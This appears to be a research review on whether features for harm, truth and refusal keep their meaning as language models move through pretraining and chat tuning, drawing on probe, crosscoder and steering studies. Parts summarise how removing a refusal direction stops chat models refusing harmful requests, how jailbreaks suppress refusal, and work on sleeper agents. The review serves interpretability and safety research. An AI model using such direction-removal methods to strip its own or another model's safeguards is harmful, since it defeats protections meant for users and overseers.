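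A failed transfer can still have several causes. The base model's refusal direction might have moved, or it might have represented something different, such as the subject matter of harmful requests. The later model might also use a stronger or additional signal. The result also depends on which checkpoint the probe was trained on. In our widening example, the early probe would still identify all 100 injury inputs at the later checkpoint, so it would not reveal the change. A probe trained on the later checkpoint to detect both injury and offense would reveal it, because it would miss the offensive remarks in the early model.

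Du and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for factual knowledge. They gave a model a false statement, replaced part of its activations with those from a true statement, and checked whether its answer changed from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Transferring activations from the base model to the later model almost always worked, but transferring them from the later model to the base model often failed. They concluded that the old representations still work after further training and that new ones develop alongside them. Testing only transfers from the base model would have shown the continuity but missed the new representations.

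Researchers can also compare firing with a frozen SAE. Lindsey and colleagues suggest running an SAE trained on the base model on both models, then looking for latents that fire on a prompt in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model. This gives each latent a separate activity at each checkpoint, so the harm latent in our example would fire on 100 inputs at the early checkpoint and 160 at the later one. A crosscoder loses this information because each of its latents has one activity shared across checkpoints. The SAE comparison works only if the feature's direction has stayed the same or the researcher has corrected for its movement.

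### Contrast sets

A probe trained on harmful and harmless text may learn any property that separates them, including tone or topic. To find out which one it learned, the researcher needs text in which those properties vary independently. Separating injury from offensiveness takes four groups of text: a polite request for a poison recipe, a threat full of insults, an insult with no threat, and a soup recipe. Each additional property doubles the number of groups, so separating injury, offensiveness, illegality and explicit harm vocabulary takes sixteen.

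A small contrast set can show how latents differ, as it did for two chat-only latents from Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder. One had an activity of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and 0 on a hostile remark about French people, while the other had 0 on the question and 47.9 on the remark. Labeling both "harmful content" would have hidden this difference. However, these two prompts don't show how either latent responds to a polite insult or an implied threat.

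Some of Du and colleagues' truth datasets contain negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which pairs a city with the right country but is false. A feature for familiar word pairings would therefore respond differently to these statements than a feature for truth.

Contrast sets can also test a latent's effects. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* strengthened its latents for Chinese Communist Party alignment and American exceptionalism while the model answered prompts about other countries, to check whether they represented propaganda or national pride in general. The model still began to produce text about the Chinese Communist Party in one case and American exceptionalism in the other, which suggests that the latents' effects were specific to those countries.

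### Steering and removal at both checkpoints

Two probes can agree on every input even if one model ignores the property that they measure. To test for an effect, the researcher can remove the harm component from an activation *a* by computing

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *d*)*d*,

where *d* is the harm direction at that checkpoint, scaled to length one. Removing the component is safer than switching off one latent, because absorption can spread a feature over several latents, as it did with "short".

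*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also tested whether steering transfers between models. The researchers derived directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behavior in Llama 3.1 8B without using the crosscoder. None was close to any of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents, with highest cosine similarities of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. To translate each direction to Qwen3-8B, they found the shared latents most similar to it and averaged those latents' Qwen vectors, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction produced answers much like Llama's.

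This is good evidence that the shared dictionary lined up the two models usefully, but weaker evidence that the sycophancy feature has the same meaning in both. Steering shows what a model does when pushed along a direction, but not which inputs would normally activate that direction. A feature that had widened from injury to include offense could have the same effect when strengthened at either checkpoint. The removal test therefore needs to cover every group in the contrast set.

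The possible results, after alignment, are as follows.

| What happened | Early probe on injury | Early probe on offensive remarks | Effect of removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | Same | Same | Same |
| Reweighting | Same | Same | Stronger or weaker |
| Widening | Same | Rises | Extends to offensive remarks |
| Replacement | Falls | Rises | Shifts to offensive remarks |

Real results will probably be less clear, especially if a feature has widened and lost influence at the same time.

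### Planted changes

Researchers can measure how often these tests fail only by using them on cases where they know what changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues came close to creating a known change of meaning when they varied how often each artificial feature fired in both models at once. This produced equal numbers of latents specific to each model, as expected from the replacement example, even though the two models had the same set of features.

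In real language models, planted changes have usually been new behaviors, such as those of the sleeper agents that Bricken and colleagues studied, and these may be too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models on narrow subjects left strong biases in their activations. The difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. A method that detects such a change might still miss a small shift in a concept that the model already had.

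A closer test would fine-tune two copies of one checkpoint to judge whether messages are harmful. Both would train on the same messages, but only one would learn to count offensive remarks as harm. Any difference between the copies should then come from the labels or from chance. A third copy with the original labels and a different training order would show how much comes from chance. Repeating the dictionary training with other seeds would help rule out accidental splits, but not absorption, because the sparsity penalty rewards it in every run.

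### What agreement on a corpus leaves open

All of these tests compare checkpoints on a sample of text, and two candidate meanings can agree on the whole sample and differ elsewhere. In the widening example, the cosine between the early and later firing patterns is

100 / √(100 × 160) ≈ 0.79,

which is low enough to attract attention. If the sample had contained only two of the offensive remarks, the cosine would have been 0.99. With none, it would have been exactly 1. The later feature would be equally wide in all three cases.

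A larger sample increases confidence only about the kind of text it contains. If two checkpoints agree on 10,000 independently drawn inputs, a researcher can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to a source in which the disputed cases are common, such as messages from people looking for requests that the model fails to recognize as harmful.

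It helps to sample from text where training is most likely to have caused a change. Du and colleagues worried that their general statements were unlike the later models' training data, so they extracted 55 pairs of true and false statements from that data. The places where factual knowledge affected Llama's answers were again almost identical in the base and later models, with a correlation above 0.99. This strengthens the result, but 55 pairs of simple facts can't show how the models would handle disputed or unfamiliar claims.

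The problem is harder for values than for first letters. Chanin and colleagues could find the gap at "short" because spelling determines the right answer for every word. There is no comparable list of right answers for harm, so a contrast set can separate only the rival meanings that someone thought to include. Some rivals may differ only in situations that have not yet arisen, and in philosophers' Twin Earth cases, two thinkers mean different things even though they are identical inside.

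## Do features keep their meaning through pretraining and continued pretraining?

Three teams have used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining, in open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. They studied grammar, word classes and other patterns in ordinary text, and none tracked a feature for harm or honesty. Other researchers have studied moral and truth representations during pretraining, but generally with probes trained afresh at each checkpoint. Such probes can show when a distinction becomes readable from the activations, but not whether the same feature represents it from one checkpoint to the next.

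### Features that form around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the randomly initialized network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others, which the researchers call emergent features, began to form at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Some of these appeared abruptly and others gradually.

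Before step 1,000, the models seem to have learned mostly token statistics. Their predictions quickly came to match how often each token occurs and how often it follows the token before it, and the training loss approached the lowest value those statistics alone allow. A concept like harm has probably not formed by then, so a checkpoint from this period is a poor baseline for tracking it.

In Pythia-160M, the directions of emergent latents before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions afterwards. The directions then rotated slowly, and at the final checkpoint they were still clearly similar to those just after step 1,000. This slow rotation is better evidence of relocation than the early change, because emergent latents have very little decoder norm before step 1,000 and their early directions may be mostly noise.

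More complex features tended to form later, but the link was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 randomly chosen emergent latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between this rating and the step at which the latent peaked was 0.309, so complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in timing. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents that detect a repeated sequence, or a particular kind of context, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A harm feature that covered both threats and requests for poison would presumably count as complex, but we can't predict from such a weak correlation when it would form.

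### What the persistence figure shows

Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-160M, most emergent latents lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints.

That figure is easy to misread because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, with 11 of the 32 coming before step 1,000. A latent that never faded would score 21/32 (66%) if it formed at step 1,000, but only 8/32 (25%) if it formed at step 47,000, even though it would have lasted for two-thirds of training. A score above 60% therefore means that an emergent latent was present at nearly every checkpoint from step 1,000 on, while a low score may only mean that the latent formed late.

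A latent that persists across checkpoints may not keep its meaning, though. A crosscoder gives each latent the same firing pattern at every checkpoint, so a long lifetime shows only that this pattern kept helping to reconstruct the activations.

At each checkpoint, the researchers trained probes to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether a latent was active. The probes' error fell as the latent's decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. So a checkpoint where a latent has a large norm usually contains the information needed to predict when the latent fires. This makes it less likely that a long-lived latent draws its activity from only a few checkpoints. But a probe with a low overall error can still be wrong about a small group of inputs, and a gradual change of meaning would probably start with a small group.

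There is also direct evidence that some firing patterns change. In the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, three latents all fired on long passages containing repeated text, but each was present during a different stretch of training. Ge and colleagues searched for latents with similar directions in dictionaries of several sizes. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such latent was present at each checkpoint in every dictionary, but larger dictionaries had more of them in succession over training. They suggest that the feature's firing pattern was changing subtly, and that a large dictionary has enough latents to represent each version separately.

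If so, the measured lifetime of a concept depends partly on dictionary size. A small dictionary may represent the concept's whole history with one latent, so that it looks stable, while a large one may split that history among several latents, so that the concept seems to be repeatedly lost and replaced. Neither description fits a single feature that shifts gradually. This splitting was rare, so it doesn't overturn the general finding. However, the researchers looked for it by comparing similar directions, so they could have missed a feature that rotated as its meaning changed.

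### Features that gain and lose influence

To see when models rely on particular features, Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They measured how much individual latents helped the model choose the right verb form.

Their measure starts from

*m* = log *p*(wrong verb) − log *p*(correct verb).

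A latent's indirect effect is the value of *m* after removing the latent minus its value before, so a positive effect means the latent was helping. Suppose a model completes "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" 60% of the time and "is" 20% of the time. Then *m* = log(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.10. If removing a latent for plural nouns makes the two verbs equally likely, *m* rises to 0, and the latent's effect is 1.10. In practice, the researchers estimate these effects from gradients instead of removing each latent in turn.

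The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total, ignoring signs. If the plural latent has effects of 0.22, 0.88 and 1.10 at three successive checkpoints, the total is 2.20 and the shares are

(0.1, 0.4, 0.5).

This latent hardly mattered at first and then became important. The shares don't measure the size of the effect. They also omit its sign, so a latent that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would appear to have kept the same role.

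The table gives some of the results for Pythia-1B after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

| What the latent responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The string "man", usually as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
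| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The latent for "man" lost almost all its influence and then regained it. Someone who compared only the first two checkpoints would have concluded that the model had stopped using it. Other latents had about the same influence at each checkpoint. One in BLOOM, which responds to relative pronouns such as "who" and "que" in several languages, had shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32.

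Latents for particular tokens generally gave way to latents for broader grammatical categories. In BLOOM, some single-language latents also seemed to give way to ones that respond to several languages. For number agreement, the ten most influential latents overlapped more between languages at the last checkpoint than at the earlier ones, especially for languages written in Latin script. Hindi shared fewer latents with the others, and most of those it shared responded to punctuation or brackets.

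Bayazit and colleagues observed specific latents losing influence while general ones gained it, which doesn't show that individual features became more general. Finding out whether old features widened or new ones replaced them would require the tests for migration in the last section. The researchers also labelled the latents by reading the examples that activated them most strongly, which they acknowledge is partly subjective.

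The most influential latents changed even while behavior stayed stable. Pythia's accuracy on the agreement tasks was stable between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, yet many of the most influential latents were specific to one of those two checkpoints. Similarly, Ge and colleagues found that for sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", three different latents were the most influential at different points in Pythia-160M's training. Stable behavior is therefore weak evidence for stable features. A model could refuse harmful requests equally often at two checkpoints while relying on different features.

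### The output layer has its own timetable

Dating a feature by the model's behavior can also be misleading because a model has to learn how to express what it represents. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and that token's row in the readout matrix. Training changes both the rows and the activations, so a model may start giving the right answer because either one has improved.

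In an example from He and colleagues, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When they applied the readout from the end of training to the same activation, "are" scored higher.

To see when the readout develops, the researchers fitted crosscoders to its rows at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). Around the same time, probes began to detect word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows. In Pythia-160M, they could detect all 35 categories tested by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B's readout seemed to reorganize most at 1% to 3% of its main pretraining stage, but this peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

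The Pythia window includes step 1,000, where Ge and colleagues found that features start to form in the middle layers. The two crosscoders share parts of their design, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence. But He and colleagues also measured movement in the readout without a dictionary, and the largest movement came just before that window.

During this period, a model's activations can encode a distinction well before its answers reflect it. By step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's final activations could tell whether a subject was singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy on simple sentences. The model's own choice of verb was still at chance, so a behavioral test would have dated the distinction too late.

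The researchers also tested whether the readout affects the timing by training small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout developed earlier and closed the gap between probe and behavior sooner, while final performance was nearly the same. This is good evidence that it does, although the models had only 31 million parameters and there was one run per setting. The results of swapping readouts are harder to interpret. In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, swapping in the final readout raised accuracy on agreement from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 57% after the researchers rotated that readout to match the early one as closely as possible, so the gain depended on the final readout's particular coordinates.

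The same problem could affect claims about values. If a model first completed "Hurting people for fun is" with "wrong" at step 2,000, it might have represented the moral distinction earlier and learned to express it only at that step. The problem should be much smaller later in training, when each checkpoint's activations worked best with its own readout or a neighboring checkpoint's.

The choice of checkpoints matters here too. In the main Pythia-1B readout dictionary, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. A study that includes nearly random checkpoints may therefore report that training discards many more features than a study that starts slightly later would.

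### Moral distinctions during pretraining

An early study, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), applied probes to 360 pretraining checkpoints of one model, using five datasets that included TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and Toxigen (toxic language). Probe accuracy on all five rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, looked more closely at the early period. The study used 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, which cover about 76 billion tokens, or roughly 3% of the model's pretraining. One set of probes separated sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy passed 70% by step 1,000.

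But a probe can do well on those sentences by recognizing words like "betrayed". A second set used milder words whose moral significance depends on context, as when someone lies to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. Probe accuracy on this set passed 70% only at about step 5,000.

Even the milder words could reveal the answer, so Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on three kinds of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words. In the fully trained model, the probes were 85% accurate, compared with 60% for a classifier based only on which words were present. Over the early checkpoints, the probes' accuracy on this test rose from near chance to about 82% by step 9,000 and then stayed there. So the model could represent some moral distinctions in context quite early, and probes could still detect them for at least the next 27,000 steps.

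Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe at each checkpoint, so each probe could use a different direction and still score 82%. The scores therefore aren't evidence that the same feature lasted across those checkpoints. Testing persistence would mean applying the probe from step 9,000 to later checkpoints, after correcting for any rotation of the whole layer.

A companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), comes somewhat closer. It trained separate probes for six kinds of moral concern from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. At each checkpoint, it measured the cosines between the six probe directions. Rotating the whole layer would not change these cosines. The average cosine rose as follows, then declined slowly.

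| Training step | Average cosine between the six directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 |

In the fully trained model, the average was about 0.26, compared with 0.01 for six non-moral distinctions such as tense and topic. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but it could be emotional charge rather than morality. Reblitz-Richardson did not test that alternative.

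The arrangement of the six directions seems to form early and then change slowly. This would be expected if the underlying concepts were stable, but the average cosine can miss some changes. If the directions for care and authority swapped places, the set of cosines would be the same, and so would the average. The measurement is also fragile because each probe was trained on only 32 sentence pairs. An earlier version of the analysis showed sudden jumps at some checkpoints, which disappeared once the probes used a fixed random seed.

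These results come from a single model with about a billion parameters, but there is some evidence that other base models represent similar distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven of them and found separable directions for all five kinds of moral concern it examined. However, it compared finished base models with their chat versions, so it doesn't show how the directions developed during pretraining.

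### How a truth direction could form

Truth is a useful case because there is a detailed account of why a model would learn to represent it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps a model predict the next. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned were certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as if false events were scattered at random.

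The researchers built a small artificial language to test the idea. Each example names a subject and an attribute, such as France's capital and Paris, followed by a second subject and attribute. Either both attributes are correct or both are random. A one-layer transformer trained on these examples first memorized the correct pairs and only later formed a direction that separated true examples from false ones.

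The mechanism compares the memorized attribute with the one stated in the text. When the two match, parts of the activation cancel out, which makes the activation shorter. The network then rescales activations to a standard length. After a true statement, this rescaling makes the model assign a higher probability to the memorized answer for the second subject. It also creates a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

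In this toy model, a statement counts as "true" if it pairs a subject with the attribute that usually goes with it in the training data. That would agree with real truth on most simple facts but not on popular misconceptions. The toy model shows one way a truth direction could arise, but it doesn't show that Pythia or OLMo acquired theirs this way.

### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, developers resume next-token training on new text, often from a specialized field such as medicine or law. This could unintentionally change a value-relevant feature. For example, lethal doses often come up alongside threats or distress in ordinary text, but toxicology papers report them as routine measurements. A model trained on many such papers might stop treating questions about lethal doses as harmful, or it might learn to distinguish the two settings.

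The account by Ravfogel and colleagues suggests that a feature's firing pattern can also change while its job stays the same. Suppose a country changes its capital and continued pretraining teaches the model the new one. A truth feature like the one in the toy model would then respond differently to sentences about the old and new capitals, but it would still compare statements with what the model has memorized. A test based only on firing patterns would count this change as migration.

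None of the three crosscoder studies covers continued pretraining, and the probe studies contain little evidence about it. In the closest experiment, a small one, Reblitz-Richardson trained OLMo-2 1B further from step 1,000 on one of three texts: fables and fairy tales, writing by Darwin, or repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong". The training used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Afterwards, moral probes were 74% to 75% accurate in all three cases.

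The three models differed more when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to their activations and measured how much it took to bring the probes close to chance. The model trained on moral statements tolerated the least noise, scoring 1.37 after correction for the overall size of the activations, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. Its difference from the model trained on stories was only just distinguishable from zero. Repeating moral statements in training may have made the moral distinction less robust, but the evidence is weak.

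This experiment also started from a model that had barely learned to recognize moral words, whereas developers normally continue pretraining from a finished base model. Because the experiment used newly trained probes, it can't show whether any feature kept its meaning.

To test this directly, researchers could continue training one copy of a finished base model on toxicology papers and another on the same amount of general text. They could then apply the original model's harm probe to both copies, using examples that separate lethal doses from threats and hostile language. The copy trained on general text would show how much the feature drifts with any further training.

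## What does chat tuning do to features for refusal, truth and harm?

Chat tuning turns a base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Researchers have studied its internal effects mainly in open models with up to about 9 billion parameters. In those models, chat tuning seems to barely change the truth direction and to strengthen a tendency to refuse that the base model often already has. Chat models also contain latents for particular kinds of request, but it is less clear whether these are new features or base-model features used in a new setting.

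### Kinds of request in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues classified 134 latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder as chat-only, and several of these respond to requests that the model might refuse. To interpret a latent, the researchers read examples that activated it to different degrees, guessed what it responded to, and tested the guess on their own prompts. The table extends the earlier comparison of two such latents to four latents and four prompts, and gives each latent's highest activity.

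| What the latent seems to respond to | How to build a bomb | Why men are so evil | Dislike of French people | Whether sex should hurt | Share of activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 | 54% |
| Stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 | 32% |
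| Sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 | 48% |

A researcher looking for "the harm feature" in this model would have to choose between latents. The broadest latent responds to all four prompts, including an innocent medical question, while the latent for harmful instructions responds only to the prompt about a bomb.

The latents also affect what the model writes. The researchers added a latent's direction to the chat model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model declined to give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. For the stereotype latent, the researchers had to use five times its highest recorded activity, and the model then warned about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese. The model eventually answered the question in both cases, so neither latent completely controls refusal.

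Two other chat-only latents concern honesty and the model's persona. One has an activation of 48 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on the claim that it is in Paris. The other responds to questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?"

### A new concept or a new place?

Gemma's chat format puts special markers, called template tokens, around each turn of a conversation. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, and that 67% have at least a third of their activations on them. One latent, which fires after the model has refused a request, has 97% of its activations on template tokens.

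The researchers also repeated their patching test, replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at the template tokens only. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's normal ones as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents they had tested. Much of the difference between the two models at this layer is therefore at a few tokens.

Chat tuning might teach a model to store a summary of the request at the last template tokens. These tokens come just before the reply, and each position in a language model can collect information from earlier positions, so they are a convenient place for a summary. A base model has had little or no training on these tokens, so it probably hasn't learned to put a summary there, even if its activations at the word "bomb" already represent the request as dangerous.

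A crosscoder would represent an existing feature as a new latent if the chat model began using it on additional tokens. Suppose both models have a harm feature with activity 2 on "bomb", but only the chat model repeats it on the template token. If the shared harm latent also fired there, it would wrongly add a vector of length 2 to the base model's reconstruction, giving a squared error of 4. A chat-only latent avoids this error. It would also pass both latent-scaling tests, because the base model contains nothing along that direction on the tokens where the latent fires. Dumas and colleagues likewise expect a crosscoder to learn chat-specific latents when the chat model reuses old ones in a new context.

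Whether to call this migration depends on whether an input means a token or a whole message. The feature fires on different tokens after chat tuning, but the same requests activate it in both models. This is closer to relocation, although the feature is now available to later layers at a new position in the text rather than in a new direction.

The explanation is plausible for the latent that fires after a refusal, but it accounts for only some of the latents in the table. The latent for harmful instructions has 73% of its activations on ordinary tokens, where the base model receives the same words. The base model may still process those words differently inside an unfamiliar format, which could be tested by giving both models the same request without the template. As reported earlier, none of the 134 latents has a close copy among the shared or base-only latents. If the chat model is reusing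 a concept the base model already had, it must be using a noticeably different direction.

The other two latents need separate explanations. Only 16% of the false-information latent's activations are on template tokens. This latent might be an old feature for false statements, or a narrower one for user mistakes that the assistant should correct. Testing it on a false sentence in an encyclopedia article, outside any conversation, would help distinguish the two.

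The latent for personal questions is the weakest candidate for a new concept. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, among the highest of the 134, so other latents already supply much of its direction in the base model. Dumas and colleagues also replaced the layers of base Gemma with chat layers, a few at a time. With only the early layers replaced, the hybrid's answers identified it as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. They correctly named Gemma and Google only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the early chat layers represent "I am a chatbot" and that the remaining base layers turn this into the most familiar chatbot in their training data. If so, chat tuning has attached an existing concept of a chatbot to the model itself.

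These latents all come from layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, and other layers may have changed differently. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that safety tuning produces a distinct pattern of changes across layers.

### Truth directions carry over

The clearest evidence that features carry over from base to chat models comes from Du and colleagues' experiments on truth. They used six sets of simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical symbols, training a probe on five sets and testing it on the sixth. On the chat model's activations, the accuracy of the probe from base Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 2.3 percentage points below to 3.8 points above that of the chat model's own probe. For Mistral 7B, the range was from 0.2 points below to 4.7 points above.

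To test effects, the researchers asked the models whether statements were true, and added or subtracted the truth direction. For false statements, they measured

(*P*<sub>after</sub> − *P*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>before</sub>),

where *P* is the average probability of answering "TRUE" minus that of answering "FALSE". If *P* rises from −0.8 to 0.64, the result is 1.44 / 1.8 = 0.8, or 80% of the largest possible shift. In the Llama chat model, the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on the six sets, and the model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. The two never differed by more than 0.04 on the same set.

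The feature's direction, readings and effects all stayed much the same, so the simplest conclusion is that it persisted through chat tuning, at least for short, uncontroversial statements.

Chat models tend to be more confident than their base models. To find out why, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which make predictions more or less spread out without changing their order. They picked ten from the last layer of each model, and the base and tuned versions had eight to ten in common. Those neurons therefore can't explain the difference in confidence, and its cause remains unknown.

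### Base models already refuse

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each model that controlled refusal. Removing that direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chat tuning creates this direction, using 100 harmful requests. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base versions of Qwen and Gemma produced more refusals, and removing it nearly eliminated them. For these two models, chat tuning looks like reweighting, because it strengthened an existing mechanism.

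The base models could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT conversations that were already on the web, and outsiders can't inspect the pretraining data for Qwen or Gemma. LLaMA 1, whose training data predate ChatGPT's release, also refused about half the requests. However, its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction did not prevent them. Chat tuning may have added a different mechanism in this case, or the older model may have been too weak for a clean test. One of the researchers adds in the post's discussion that Pythia 12B, whose public training data also predate ChatGPT, refused 13% of the requests. When a system prompt described a polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand.

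### A transfer that works better in one direction

Du and colleagues had limited success using the base model's refusal direction in the chat model. They scored an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". The table gives the refusal rates.

| Chat model | Harmful requests, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
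|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The table supports this for Llama and Gemma but less so for Qwen, where removing the base model's refusal direction eliminated most refusals.

Part of the difference between truth and refusal may come from the method. For truth, the researchers gave both models the same statements and took the activation at the last token. For refusal, they used official templates for the chat models and substitutes for the base models, then chose the position that worked best for each model. In Llama, the base and chat directions came from different positions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's base and chat directions came from the same layer and the last position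 of very similar templates.

Removing the base direction from the Llama base model lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. This also gives some support to the earlier suggestion that the direction represents the subject matter of those requests.

A toy example shows how this could produce a one-way transfer even if the refusal feature never moved. The first number in each activation represents refusal, and the second represents dangerous subject matter. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests is (0.5, 2) in the base model and (3, 0.5) in the chat model, so the cosine between these differences is only 0.40.

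- Adding the chat difference to the base model raises refusal by 3, which is plenty.
- Adding the base difference to the chat model raises refusal by only 0.5.
- Removing the base direction from the chat activation (3, 0.5) leaves about (2.7, −0.7), so the model still refuses.
- Removing the chat direction from the base activation (0.5, 2) leaves about (−0.3, 1.9), so the model no longer refuses.

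This matches what the two teams found in Gemma 2 9B, even though chat tuning in the example only strengthened refusal and weakened the signal for subject matter. Reweighting could therefore explain the low similarity that Du and colleagues measured, but so could relocation or a new refusal feature. Researchers could narrow this down by comparing harmful requests that the base model refuses with those it answers, which would keep the subject matter roughly constant.

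They also tested a Llama model from the Tulu project, which had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. Meta and the Tulu developers tuned the same base model separately, so the Tulu model is not an earlier stage of Meta's chat model. Adding the Tulu model's refusal direction to Meta's model made it refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing that direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. Both models may have built on something already in the base model, although similar training examples could have had the same effect.

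### One direction and several reasons

Removing the Tulu model's own refusal direction lowered its refusal rate only from 99% to 79%, so one direction doesn't account for refusal in every chat model. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal and that form cones with several dimensions.

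*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions differed, but those for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Analysis with SAEs suggests this is because the categories share a core of refusal latents, while other latents specific to each category affect the style of the refusal.

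This fits the cheese experiment, in which two latents led to refusals with different justifications. It also means that comparing checkpoints could lead to opposite conclusions about refusal, depending on whether researchers track the shared core or the latents for one category.

Recognizing harm is separate from refusing. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This resembles reweighting caused by a prompt, and training could have the same effect.

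Du and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one of two answers. Training against toxic language didn't remove the vectors that promote it. Instead, the model learned many small adjustments that bypass them. This is a fairly clear case of reweighting, and any later training that reverses the adjustments could make the model use the old vectors again.

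### Expressed values and what lies behind them

All these comparisons use finished models, so they can't show when a change happened during chat tuning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed checkpoints throughout the process, but it measured answers rather than activations. Each checkpoint gave five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The *drift* is the change in the average probability between two checkpoints.

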